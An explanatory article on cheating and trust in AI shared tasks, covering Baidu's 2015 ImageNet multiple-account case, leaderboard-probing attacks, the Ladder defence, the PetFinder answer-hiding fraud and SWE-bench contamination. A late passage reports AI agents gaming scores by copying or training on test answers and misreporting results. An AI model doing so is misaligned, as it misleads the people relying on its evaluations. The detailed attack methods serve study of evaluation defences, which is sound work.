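# Trust in shared-task evaluation: preventing cheating and protecting participants' code and hospital data

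## How shared tasks work, and who has to trust whom

A shared task is a contest in which many groups attempt the same defined problem and an organiser scores them all on the same test data. Some fields call it a challenge, a competition or an evaluation campaign. The American defence research agency DARPA adopted the format in 1986 to advance machine translation (Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023, in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*), and researchers now use it for problems as different as web search and protein folding. People who choose the data and the measure for judging their own method tend to make it look better than it is, even unintentionally, whereas in a shared task someone else chooses both.

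Participants have to trust the organizer, and often also a third party whose platform hosts the contest. *Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) counts 367 AI contests in 2023 that offered more than $1,000 in prizes or were tied to a conference. Of these, 317 ran on a third party's platform, such as Google's Kaggle.

### From announcement to ranking

In a hypothetical shared task, a hospital owns 1,000 CT scans of the liver and wants software that spots tumours. A research institute agrees to organise the contest. A company that sells imaging software and a team of university doctoral students sign up to take part.

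Most of the institute's work comes before the announcement. It fixes the question (does this scan show a tumour, yes or no?), settles the terms of data use with lawyers and an ethics board, and asks radiologists to go through every scan. Their verdicts become the ground truth, the correct answers the institute will use to score participants. The institute then divides the scans into three sets. Six hundred become training data, which the hospital has cleared for release. Participants receive these scans with the answers so that their programs can learn from them. Another 100 are for practice. The last 300 are the test data, and the institute keeps their answers secret.

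Stolovitzky and colleagues recommend a dry run at this stage, in which staff or mock participants attempt the task to find out whether the data suffice and whether a trivial trick solves it. In this task, a program that always answers "no tumour" nearly does, because only 30 of the 300 test scans show a tumour and the program is right on the other 90 per cent. The institute therefore decides to rank programs by the number of tumours they find, with a cap on false alarms.

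After the launch, both participants submit attempts on the practice scans for several months, and a public table of scores, called a leaderboard, shows who is ahead. The institute limits the number of attempts because a participant with unlimited tries could work out hidden answers by trial and error. At the deadline, each participant sends one final entry, which the institute scores on the test data before publishing the ranking. The company finds 27 of the 30 tumours and the students find 25. If someone had leaked the answers for three of the tumours the students missed, the students would have won.

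*TriALS* (2026) describes a real contest on outlining liver lesions in CT scans that ran much like this. Development lasted from April to August 2025, and the final phase took up September. Each team could make at most three validation submissions and one test submission per task.

### Sending answers or sending the program

In one version of the example, called run submission, the institute hands out the 300 test scans without the answers, and each participant runs its program on its own computers and returns a file of 300 verdicts. In the language-processing contest described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), teams likewise received unlabelled test data, sent back predictions, and saw the answers only after the event. Organisers like run submission because it takes them little effort. But the scans have to leave the hospital, and nothing stops the company from paying a radiologist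 to read them and typing the results into the file.

In a software submission, participants send in their program and the organiser runs it on test data the participants never see. They can send source code, which programmers write and can read, or a compiled binary, the version a computer runs, which is very hard for people to read. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a contest on detecting false output from language models, teams filled in a prepared notebook (a document that holds runnable code) and the organisers ran it on hidden test sets.

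A program that works on the students' computer may well fail on the institute's because it expects certain libraries and settings. Packaging the program together with what it expects solves this problem. The early contest platforms TIRA and VISCERAL used virtual machines. A virtual machine is a whole computer imitated in software, with its own operating system. A container, which is lighter, holds a program and everything the program needs but uses the core of the host's operating system. The draft *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines containers as operating system virtualization combined with software packaging.

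To stop a packaged program from sending data out, the organiser also needs a sandbox, a closed environment in which the program has no network access and cannot reach other files. Under the plan for the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), entries run on the organisers' servers without an internet connection, with an hour of computing per problem.

### The case for moving programs instead of data

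Hanbury, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation-as-a-Service*, made the general argument for software submission in a white paper that grew out of a workshop in Sierre, Switzerland, in March 2015 and first appeared that year. All major organisers, they wrote, still handed out data and collected results. They proposed the reverse: the data sit on one central infrastructure and participants reach them only there, by sending in programs or through a controlled interface. (Medical researchers often say "model-to-data" for the same idea.)

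They give three reasons why handing out data often fails. First, some collections are huge. A realistic test of web search can need petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, and organisers were still posting hard disks. Second, some data are confidential or legally restricted. The law generally lets hospitals share anonymised records, but only software can anonymise them at scale, and the data's owners usually do not trust it. Search companies stopped giving researchers their query logs after AOL's 2006 release ended in a debacle. The music contest MIREX has had participants upload programs since 2005 because copyright forbids the organisers to share the recordings. Third, some data change constantly. A firm that recommends news articles wants to know what today's readers will click on, and a fixed, anonymised archive is too far removed from that to interest it.

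Better networks might solve the size problem, but they don't solve confidentiality, because the concern there is what the recipient might do with the data. If participants send their programs to the data instead, they have to trust whoever receives the programs.

Hanbury and colleagues therefore set out who is involved. They distinguish the data owner (in the example, the hospital), the competition organiser (the institute), the infrastructure owner, who supplies the computers (say, a cloud firm), and the participants. They then propose three kinds of agreement:

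- A data agreement between data owner and infrastructure owner regulates how the data may be used and whether the computers are certified to hold them.
- A participation agreement between organiser and participant covers withdrawal and the publication of results, for instance a ban on using them in advertisements.
- A coordinators' agreement between organiser and infrastructure owner fixes what the coordinators may do, including whether they may run the submitted programs on further data.

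These agreements form a chain from hospital to cloud firm to institute to company. Under the scheme, the hospital has no agreement with the company whose program will read its scans, and the company has none with the cloud firm that will store its program. If something goes wrong at one end, the party at the other end has to work back through each agreement in turn. The white paper acknowledges that someone still has to define a clear chain of liabilities, and that a participant's signature may be hard to enforce in another country. The journal version, *Evaluation-as-a-Service for the Computational Sciences* (Hopfgartner, Hanbury and colleagues, 2018), adds that the EU's data protection regulation of 2018 makes transparent agreements even more necessary.

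Shared tasks need trust as well as contracts. In their white paper, Hanbury and colleagues write that people will take part only if they believe that the contest is objective, that cheating is impossible and that everyone has the same chances. Companies also want their code protected, and hospitals have to be sure that no data leave the infrastructure. Hanbury and colleagues think such trust "can likely only be built over time", through long experience. They base this on their own judgement as people who ran such contests, and cite no survey of companies or hospitals. A long record without scandal would not prove that nobody cheated, because cheating can go unnoticed.

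### Four promises and who can break them

The passage contains four promises: there will be no cheating, chances will be equal, code will stay secret, and data will stay on the host infrastructure (the computers that store the protected data and run the submitted programs). Different people could break each promise.

Participants can cheat by registering fake teams to get round a submission limit, which Stolovitzky and colleagues want the rules to forbid explicitly. They can also write a program that tampers with the scoring. The contest system in *Online Submission and Evaluation System Design for Competition Operations* (2025) isolates the evaluation environment and overwrites any protected file that a participant has altered, but it still relies on audits and a rule for excluding offenders. The institute's own staff could also cheat, by passing answers to a friend or by swapping test scans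 once the entries are in. To detect swapping, Cruz and Aji propose in *LLM Olympiad* (2026) that the organiser publish a hash of the sealed test set before scoring. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, so any later change to the file would produce a different one.

Equal chances depend mostly on the organiser, who knows the data before anyone else and sometimes competes too. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about 100 language-processing tasks from 2014 to 2016 and found that organisers took part in 5.8 per cent of them. On a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last, organisers' teams averaged 0.08, and teams without any company member averaged 0.52. The paper suggests that this gap can be explained by organisers mostly entering small contests, with 3.5 teams on average. But the number of teams alone cannot explain it, because the average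 rank on this scale is 0.5 however many teams enter. Weak opposition or early access to the data might explain the gap, but these figures are not enough to tell which. TriALS let organiser-affiliated teams compete but kept them off the public leaderboard and gave them no awards.

Money also gives some teams an advantage. Teams with company members averaged about 0.22 in the same survey, and one 2013 translation entry did better because it used a terabyte of memory, which its rivals probably lacked. Nissim and colleagues do not think organisers should try very hard to fix this, because they value progress in the field more than fair competition. They would also let organisers compete, as long as the reports disclose it.

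Participants have to trust the organiser and the infrastructure owner to keep their code secret, because both receive it. On the free platforms CodaLab and Codabench, organisers can open the uploaded files from their control panel, as Adrien Pavão explains in a tutorial for the handbook that Ustyuzhanin and Carlens also wrote for. This helps organisers catch cheats, but it also means that any institute employee with a login can download the product of the company in the example.

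Data that are meant to stay with the host can still leak if the host's security is poor, and Hanbury and colleagues warn that the organiser may be held responsible. Data can also leak through the submitted program. Scores, logs and error messages go back to the participant, and a program that has read a patient's record can write parts of it into a log. Wei-Wei Tu and Pavão, in another chapter of the handbook, note that participants who cannot look at the data need detailed logs to find their mistakes, but that organisers should limit the size of those logs to prevent leaks. They also explain that organisers can attach their own computers to CodaLab, so that confidential data never pass through the platform's servers and fewer parties have to be trusted with them.

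The choice between the two forms of submission shifts the risk from one party to another.

| Promise | Run submission | Software submission |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | Participants hold the test inputs and can label them by hand | Participants never see the test inputs, but their program may attack the scoring |
| Equal chances | Each team uses whatever computers it can afford | All programs run on the same machines, which may suit some badly |
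| Code stays secret | The code never leaves the team | The organiser and the infrastructure owner hold a copy |
| Data stay on the host infrastructure | The test inputs go to every participant | The data stay, unless the program carries some out in its output |

### When the promises collide

The obvious way to catch cheating is to read the code. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024) recommends peer review of the winners' programs, and the organisers of the AIMO challenge plan compliance checks after the deadline. If the company wins the liver contest and refuses to show its program, the students have only the institute's word that it won fairly. They have little reason to trust that assurance if the institute has not read the program either.

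In their white paper, Hanbury and colleagues say that firms want their code protected, but they also suggest that participants accept the broadest possible terms, ideally an open-source release, and let organisers run the programs on further data at the organisers' discretion. A firm that wants to protect its product would be unlikely to accept these terms. Nissim and colleagues propose a compromise with two tracks. Teams in the main track must release everything they used after the task, while teams that cannot do so enter a proprietary track. This allows companies to take part, but outsiders cannot reproduce the results of the proprietary track.

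Secret data also make it hard for outsiders to check the organisers' work. Hopfgartner and colleagues admit that when organisers keep full control of data and infrastructure, third parties have little or no chance to develop a different evaluation on the same data. In the liver contest, two tumours separated first place from second, and no outsider could find out if the radiologists had mislabelled three scans. Cruz and Aji propose temporary secrecy, in which teams freeze their entries, the organiser scores them, and everyone then gets to see the tasks and the scoring code. This works well for a set of mathematics problems, but a hospital cannot publish its patients' scans even after the contest is over. It could still publish a hash of the test set, which would prove that the set had not changed but not that the labels were right.

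The hardest case is when both sides have something to hide. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in safety tests of commercial AI models, where the evaluator will not reveal the test questions and the developer will not hand over the model. Two parties who distrust each other can normally agree on a computation by reading all the code before it runs. Here each side's code contains secrets, so neither will let the other read it. The paper proposes a solution that depends on enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The hospital and the company are in the same position. The hospital would like an expert to read the company's program before it runs on any scans, but the company entered the shared task on the understanding that nobody would read it.

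## Baidu and the ImageNet test server, 2015: what repeated scoring gives away

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. According to Microsoft, the dataset had about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for practice and 100,000 test images. Participants uploaded their answers for the test images (run submission), and a test server returned an error rate. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category is not among a program's five best guesses.

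Teams could also use the server between contests, and they published the error rates as research results. The upload page set one limit: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

### Two hundred submissions from thirty accounts

In early 2015 Microsoft, Google and Baidu, the Chinese search company, were competing for the lowest error rate on ImageNet. Human error was estimated at 5.1 per cent. Microsoft reported 4.94 per cent on 6 February and Google 4.82 per cent five days later. Baidu had first announced 5.98 per cent, then reported 4.58 per cent on 11 May. In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) attributed this result to a purpose-built supercomputer and a very large number of altered copies of the training images. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 percentage points, or about 240 of the 100,000 test images.

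The organisers noticed irregularities three days later. On 19 May ImageNet (2015) told the research community that one group, which it did not name, had got round the weekly limit by creating multiple accounts. On 2 June ImageNet (2015) named Baidu in a second notice, reporting that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, more than 40 of them within five days in March. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. The numbers in press reports such as *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) came from this notice, so they aren't an independent count, but Baidu also gave a total of about 200 in its apology.

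The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked the company not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months, which the press called a ban. Their reason was that any new Baidu system might build on what the team had learned from the extra scores.

Baidu first apologised for a "mistake" and added a note to its paper. The authors later withdrew *Deep Image*, citing a mistake related to server submissions. After an internal inquiry, the company dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, for directing junior engineers to exceed the submission limit. In a letter to staff signed by Andrew Ng, who led its research, Baidu said the engineers had heard rumours that other organisations also held several accounts. It added that the engineers built computer systems for a living and did not understand the danger of overfitting, and that the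 rules were somewhat ambiguous.

Wu denied cheating. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), he argued that "you" on the upload page meant a person, not a team, so his paper's five authors could make about 260 submissions in half a year. The wording allows this reading, but the reading does not explain why five people needed 30 accounts. It would also still have capped the team at ten submissions a week, a limit Wu admitted they had exceeded twice. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), called on Baidu to publish any further findings from its inquiry.

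Neither Baidu nor the organisers quantified how much the extra submissions had lowered the error rate. The organisers wrote only of "a small but potentially significant advantage".

### A better score from random guesses

The organisers described two ways a team can gain from extra submissions. It can submit many slightly different versions of its program and keep the one that happens to score best, or it can use the scores to decide what to build next. Either way, the system becomes overfitted to the test set, meaning it does better on those images but not on others.

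Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and a participant who knows none of the answers tosses a coin for each one. The participant repeats this 400 times and submits all 400 files. Each file gets about 5,000 answers right, give or take 50. The luckiest will score about 51.5 per cent, so keeping only the best file gains the participant just 1.5 percentage points or so over chance.

Combining the files raises the score much more. A file that scores 49.3 per cent is wrong on 50.7 per cent of the questions, so reversing all its answers raises its score to 50.7 per cent. The participant reverses every file that scored below 50 per cent and now has 400 files that are all slightly better than chance. The participant then submits a new file containing the most common answer to each question across the 400 files. This file scores about 56 per cent, although no correct answer has been revealed.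 On new questions the same procedure still scores 50 per cent, because the coin tosses for those questions are unrelated to the correct answers.

For *k* submissions and *n* labels, the expected score follows in four steps.

1. The number of correct answers in a random file has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. For 10,000 labels, that is 5,000 and 50.
2. After the reversals, every file lies above n/2 by the size of its original deviation. For a bell curve the average size of a deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which here makes 40 extra correct answers per file. Each file is therefore right on any given label with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ = 1/√(2πn), or 0.004.
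3. On any one label, the number of correct votes has mean k/2 + kδ and standard deviation of about √k/2. With 400 files, that is 201.6 correct votes, give or take 10.
4. The majority is right if more than k/2 votes are correct. The mean lies 2δ√k standard deviations above that line, and inserting δ turns this into √(2k/πn). The majority is therefore right with probability Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below x standard deviations above its mean.

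With k = 400 and n = 10,000 the root is 0.16, and Φ(0.16) is 0.563.

When k is much smaller than n, the formula is close to 1/2 + √(k/n)/π. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses a version of this attack that discards the bad files instead of reversing them, and proves that its gain is also at least of the order of √(k/n). Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore doubles the gain, and Baidu made roughly four times as many as the limit allowed.

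A rough calculation shows how much the Baidu team could have gained from repeated scoring. On 100,000 images, an error rate near 4.7 per cent has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. Choosing the best-scoring of 200 equally good, unrelated systems would lower the error by about 0.18 points, which is less than the lead over Google. Choosing from the permitted 48 would lower it by about 0.15. The gain would be much smaller if the systems were near-copies of each other. A deliberate voting attack could have done more. Suppose the program had two equally likely candidates for its last guess on 5,000 images. By submitting 200 random variations of those guesses and using the scores to choose between the candidates, the team could get 56 per cent of them right instead of 50. That would add about 320 correct images, more than the whole lead. Nothing in the organisers' notices suggests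 that the team did this.

### Reading labels off the log-loss score

Each accuracy score reveals little about the hidden labels because it only counts correct answers. Some contests instead use log-loss, which reveals far more. The participant assigns a probability to each possible label, the penalty for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, and the score is the average penalty. Participants can choose these probabilities so that every combination of correct labels produces a different score.

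*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows how a single average score can reveal the correct categories of two images when there are three possible categories. For the first image, the participant chooses probabilities that give a penalty of 2, 1 or 0.7, depending on which category is correct. For the second, the possible penalties are 8, 4 and 0.02. If the server returns an average of 3, the penalties must have been 2 and 4, because no other pair has that average, so the participant learns the correct category of each image.

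Whitehill tried this on a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images in three categories. In most rounds he probed six images and gave all three categories equal probability on the images he had yet to probe, so that these added a known amount to the score. A computer then searched the 729 possible combinations of six answers for the one that matched the score. After 98 submissions he had all 512 labels and a perfect score, and stood fourth out of 848 on the leaderboard without training a program on the scans. At Kaggle's limit of five submissions a day, the attack would have taken about three weeks. A follow-up paper, *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021), extends the result to any finite number of categories. Where the labels are diagnoses, such a score also reveals patient data to the participant.

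### Caps, accounts and a second test set

A submission cap keeps k small, but the gain from voting grows with the square root of k, so cutting submissions to a quarter only halves the gain. A weekly cap also allows more submissions the longer a contest runs. At ImageNet's limit of two a week, Whitehill's 98 submissions would have taken 49 weeks.

A cap on submissions also needs a rule limiting each person, or preferably each team, to one account. ImageNet had a cap, but its wording could be interpreted as Wu interpreted it, and the server accepted uploads from 30 accounts for months before the organisers noticed.

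Rounding the scores is another common precaution. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt show that this is far too fine to stop the voting attack. Rounding starts to affect that attack at about 1/√n, or one percentage point for 10,000 labels. Coarse rounding helps a good deal against the log-loss attack. Whitehill simulated a harder case for the attacker, in which the server scores an unknown quarter of the test set. The attack recovered 94 per cent of the labels when scores had five decimal places but only 39 per cent when they had one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

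The strongest of the simple defences is a second, hidden portion of the test set. On Kaggle, participants submit answers for all the test examples without knowing which belong to which portion. The server scores both portions but shows only the "public" score during the contest. The "private" score, revealed at the end, decides the ranking. Whitehill fell to 225th place under this system because his 512 images made up only a quarter of the final test set and he had nothing better than equal probabilities for the rest.

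However, splitting the test set leaves less data for each score. In the liver contest from the previous section, dividing 300 test scans equally would leave about 15 tumours in each half, too few to separate good programs. Participants can also still manipulate the public leaderboard until the end, and Whitehill points out that even a temporary top rank might impress an employer. A server that stays open all year has no final day on which to reveal the private scores. Even so, a private portion would have helped ImageNet's organisers in 2015. The Baidu team had uploaded answers for every test image, so the organisers could have compared its scores on the two portions and measured the overfitting directly.

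### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted the public leaderboard itself to be reliable, however many submissions a participant makes. Their algorithm, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it is clearly better than the participant's previous best.

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, say one percentage point, and sets the participant's best error to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, the server computes its error on the test set without showing it.
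3. If this error is lower than the displayed best by more than η, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the server displays the old best again.

The attack with 400 random files achieves almost nothing against the Ladder. The first file sets the displayed error at 50 per cent. A later file changes the display only if its error is below 49 per cent, which is two standard deviations better than average. A few of the 400 files are that good, and the first of them lowers the displayed error to about 49 per cent. The next change requires an error below 48 per cent, four standard deviations better than average, which will probably never happen. The participant therefore learns two or three scores instead of 400 and has almost no information to base the vote on.

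Blum and Hardt measure reliability by the leaderboard error. This is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed best error and the true error of the best submission so far, where "true" means on unlimited new data from the same source. For the Ladder, the probability that this gap exceeds ε + η after *t* submissions is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen η, the leaderboard error after k submissions is with high probability at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like √(k/n). The proof relies on how little a participant can see. With steps of one point, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, so a short list of dates and values records everything the participant has learned. Only a limited number of such lists are possible, and each new submission depends only on such a list,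 so the number of submissions that could ever arise is also limited. A large enough test set therefore gives accurate scores for all of them at once. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a contest of ordinary size. With 10,000 labels, 400 submissions and the best choice of η, it ensures with 95 per cent confidence only that the displayed score is within about 16 points of the true one, while the voting attack gained 6 points on an unprotected leaderboard. The attack's gain exceeds the bound only from roughly 3,000 submissions, so the case for using the Ladder in smaller contests rests on experiments.

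Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that needs no fixed step size. It accepts a new submission if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of test examples and s is the standard deviation, across those examples, of the difference between the old and new losses. Under a voting attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's stayed about as small as chance alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking differed from Kaggle's by a few swaps in the top ten, none statistically significant.

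Multiple accounts weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the test data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so 30 accounts require 30 times as much data. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that organizers don't need to know who owns which account.

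### How much overfitting happens in practice

All these attacks require someone trying to exploit the scores. Most participants just want a better program, and two studies from 2019 found that they overfit much less than the theory allows.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. If participants had overfitted to the public portion of the test set, their private scores would be worse. In 29 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within about two percentage points and went in either direction about equally often. The other five had very small test sets or public and private portions that differed in kind. The top tenth of submissions showed signs of mild overfitting, typically worth less than one percentage point.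 Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples and question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable.

The data do not fully support that last doubt. Kaggle capped submissions and awarded prizes by private score, so participants had little opportunity to overfit to the public portion and no reason to. On the ImageNet server, teams published the same score that they could improve by submitting repeatedly. An effect of "less than one point" could also be four times Baidu's lead over Google. The study is good evidence that most scores were roughly accurate, but much weaker evidence that the right team came first.

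In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Programs scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the old set. They think the new images were a little harder. If years of tuning had fitted programs to the old images, the newest programs should have gained little on the new ones, but each point of improvement on the old set came with 1.1 points on the new set, and the ranking hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the images that human workers had most reliably matched to their category, scores rose to two points above the original ones.

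Recht and colleagues modelled their new images on the validation set, not the hidden test set on the server, so their result doesn't bear directly on Baidu's 4.58 per cent. It is more reassuring in one respect, because the answers to the validation images were public and anyone could score a program on them as often as they liked, yet the ranking largely held up. They admit that they could not rule out a loss of accuracy that affects all programs equally. At the very top, the program in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, as a 0.4-point difference on the old images vanished on the new ones.

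Blum and Hardt had already offered one explanation for why there was so little overfitting. Researchers who keep a change only when it clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work. Another explanation is that the programs resemble each other and make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the highest one benefits less from luck.

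Later work mostly confirms this picture for people who are not trying to cheat. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reviews both 2019 studies and concludes that overfitting was not the main issue. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that reusing the validation data did no harm in about 60 per cent of automatic searches for a program's best settings, but did some harm in the rest.

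By 2026 AI agents were doing this kind of tuning themselves. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models on eight datasets, and scores on the validation data the agents were tuning against closely tracked scores on data they never saw. When the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, as in a one-bit Ladder, their final models were just as good or slightly better. This answers the worry that the Ladder gives honest participants too little feedback to improve. But when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

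Agents sometimes game scores without such an extreme instruction. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on a benchmark made of Kaggle contests, in which agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if their final entries had been chosen by true test score. The paper attributes the gap both to repeated use of the validation data and to agents gaming the scores they reported. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes another study, in which a user kept pressing agents to raise a score while they had access to the correct answers. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers counted 403 runs that exploited the public score, mostly by copying the answers or training on them. Stronger models did this more often, and explicitly telling agents not to use the answers mostly stopped it.

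## The PetFinder contest on Kaggle, 2019: answers hidden inside submitted code

The Baidu team gained its advantage from the scores a test server returned. Four years later, the winners of a Kaggle contest instead copied the answers directly, most likely from the organiser's public website.

PetFinder.my is a Malaysian website that advertises animals for adoption. In early 2019 it asked Kaggle's users to predict, from an animal's profile, how quickly someone would adopt it. The project page *Where did I find the data?* lists 14,993 training profiles given to contestants, each with details such as breed, age, colour, fee and number of photos, and a category for the speed of adoption. PetFinder.my (2019) announced on 10 April that about 2,000 teams had competed over three months for prizes totalling 100,000 ringgit. The organiser planned to turn the winning programs into tools that would help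 shelters write more appealing profiles.

### One pet in ten

A team of three called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping (automatically copying) them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle. Sarah Khatry of the software company DataRobot names PetFinder.my's website as the source.

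The team then hid the answers in its program. According to Khatry, it encoded them in what looked like a random identifier for each row of data. When the program processed a pet it had an answer for, it could decode the identifier and replace its own prediction with the answer. The team spread the decoding over many layers of functions with dull names like "get_dict" and "process". To someone skimming the code, this would have looked like a program loading extra data, which is normal.

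The program used the stolen answers for only about one pet in ten. PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, explained that the team wanted to keep its score "realistic". One in ten was enough, because the best teams' scores in a large contest are close together. Without the stolen answers, the program would have scored 0.427526 and come about 100th.

Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account. Correcting one prediction in ten should close roughly a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, putting the team a little below 0.5. A score of 0.912 would also have stood out immediately. It may be the score the team would have gotten by using all the scraped answers.

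Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian who was still at school when he came sixth, discovered the fraud nine months after the contest closed. He had volunteered to build the winning programs into PetFinder.my's website, so he had to understand how they worked. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one member, Pavel Pleskov, saying the evidence pointed to him as the key party. Pleskov also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai, which he had joined after the contest. He apologised on the team's behalf and said he meant to return the prize money. He wrote that he had cared about Kaggle's ranking points, never about the money.

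### What a closed machine keeps out

A hidden test set protects a contest only if participants can't find the answers elsewhere. DrivenData, a company that runs contests for social causes, has held code-execution competitions, in which participants submit software, since November 2019. Its procedure shows what such a system can and can't prevent. Gibboni's *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions* describes the procedure step by step.

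Participants train a model on their own computers, try it in a copy of the official container, and upload it. The platform runs it in a fresh container without internet access, where it can read but not alter the test data. The platform compares the predictions with the correct answers only after shutting the container down.

A program therefore can't send test data to its author or overwrite the data to improve its score, and participants can't label the test items by hand. Hand-labelling is a danger in small contests. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three early machine-learning contests, says someone labelled an entire public test set by hand within days of the launch. DrivenData's method also saves the organisers days of work getting the winners' code to run.

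Blocking internet access would not have stopped BestPetting, because its program already contained the answers. At one byte per pet, the answers for 10,000 pets take up ten kilobytes. Submissions to DrivenData can be a few hundred megabytes, and a trained model consists mostly of numbers that nobody can interpret. A team could even train its model on the scraped pets instead of including a lookup table, so that the answers became part of those numbers.

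Organisers may not know that the answers are available elsewhere. Kaggle staff describe several such cases in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. In a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data, including summary statistics and a graph, and used it to their advantage. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers had processed the files in order of category, so the timestamps revealed the answers.

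The organisers of an energy-forecasting contest did know that some of their data were public. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) explains that the organisers used those data only for the public leaderboard, not for the final ranking. Contestants still considered this a leak, and the organisers now advise against using public data even for the leaderboard.

### Reading the winners' code and banning outside data

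DrivenData has long reviewed its winners' source code, and Gibboni expects this to expose anyone who labels test data by hand. In the PetFinder contest, a reader found the fraud only after nine months, while trying to make the program work. A reviewer could have found it sooner by rebuilding the model from the training data alone and checking whether it still scored as well. Minixhofer wants Kaggle to require winners to publish their code. The rules already required an open-source licence, but he points out that such a licence lets others reuse the code without obliging the winner to show it to anyone.

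Even a careful review can miss the use of test answers if it leaves no trace in the code. In *Can we use external data?*, a thread on DrivenData's forum, a participant was told that winners must hand over their training code and would lose their prize if they had used outside data. Others were not convinced. Someone who has the test answers can try thousands of settings, keep those that do best on the test set, and submit clean training code with only those settings. The reviewer could reproduce the result exactly but could not tell whether the settings came from luck, skill or the test answers.

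Bans on outside data have the same problem, and they also exclude honest work, because many good programs start from a model that someone else trained on other data. PhysioNet, which runs contests on medical signals such as heart recordings, therefore encourages participants to use outside data. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, PhysioNet keeps one database separate until the final run whenever it can.

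Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, a million-dollar contest on recognising faked videos, shows the trouble a vague rule can cause. Facebook disqualified the apparent winners for their use of outside data. Synced (2020) reports that many participants had complained that the rule was ambiguous. Selim Seferbekov, who took first place after the disqualification, had asked how the organisers would check compliance, and a question he posted about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months.

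Running the winning program on new pets would have been a much simpler check. Pets listed after the deadline could not have been in BestPetting's scraped data, so the program would have had to rely on its own predictions and would have scored like the entry in about 100th place. PetFinder.my would have had to wait until enough of the new pets had found homes, but that would probably have taken less than nine months.

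### SWE-bench Verified: answers in the training data

Test answers can get into a language model without anyone hiding them there, because developers train these models on a large part of the public internet, which may contain the answers. Researchers call this contamination.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real problem report and the code as it stood before the repair. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and hidden tests check that it fixes the problem without breaking anything else. The projects' developers fixed all these problems long ago, and their fixes are public.

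OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 93 developers took part. The resulting benchmark was called SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and asked other companies to do the same.

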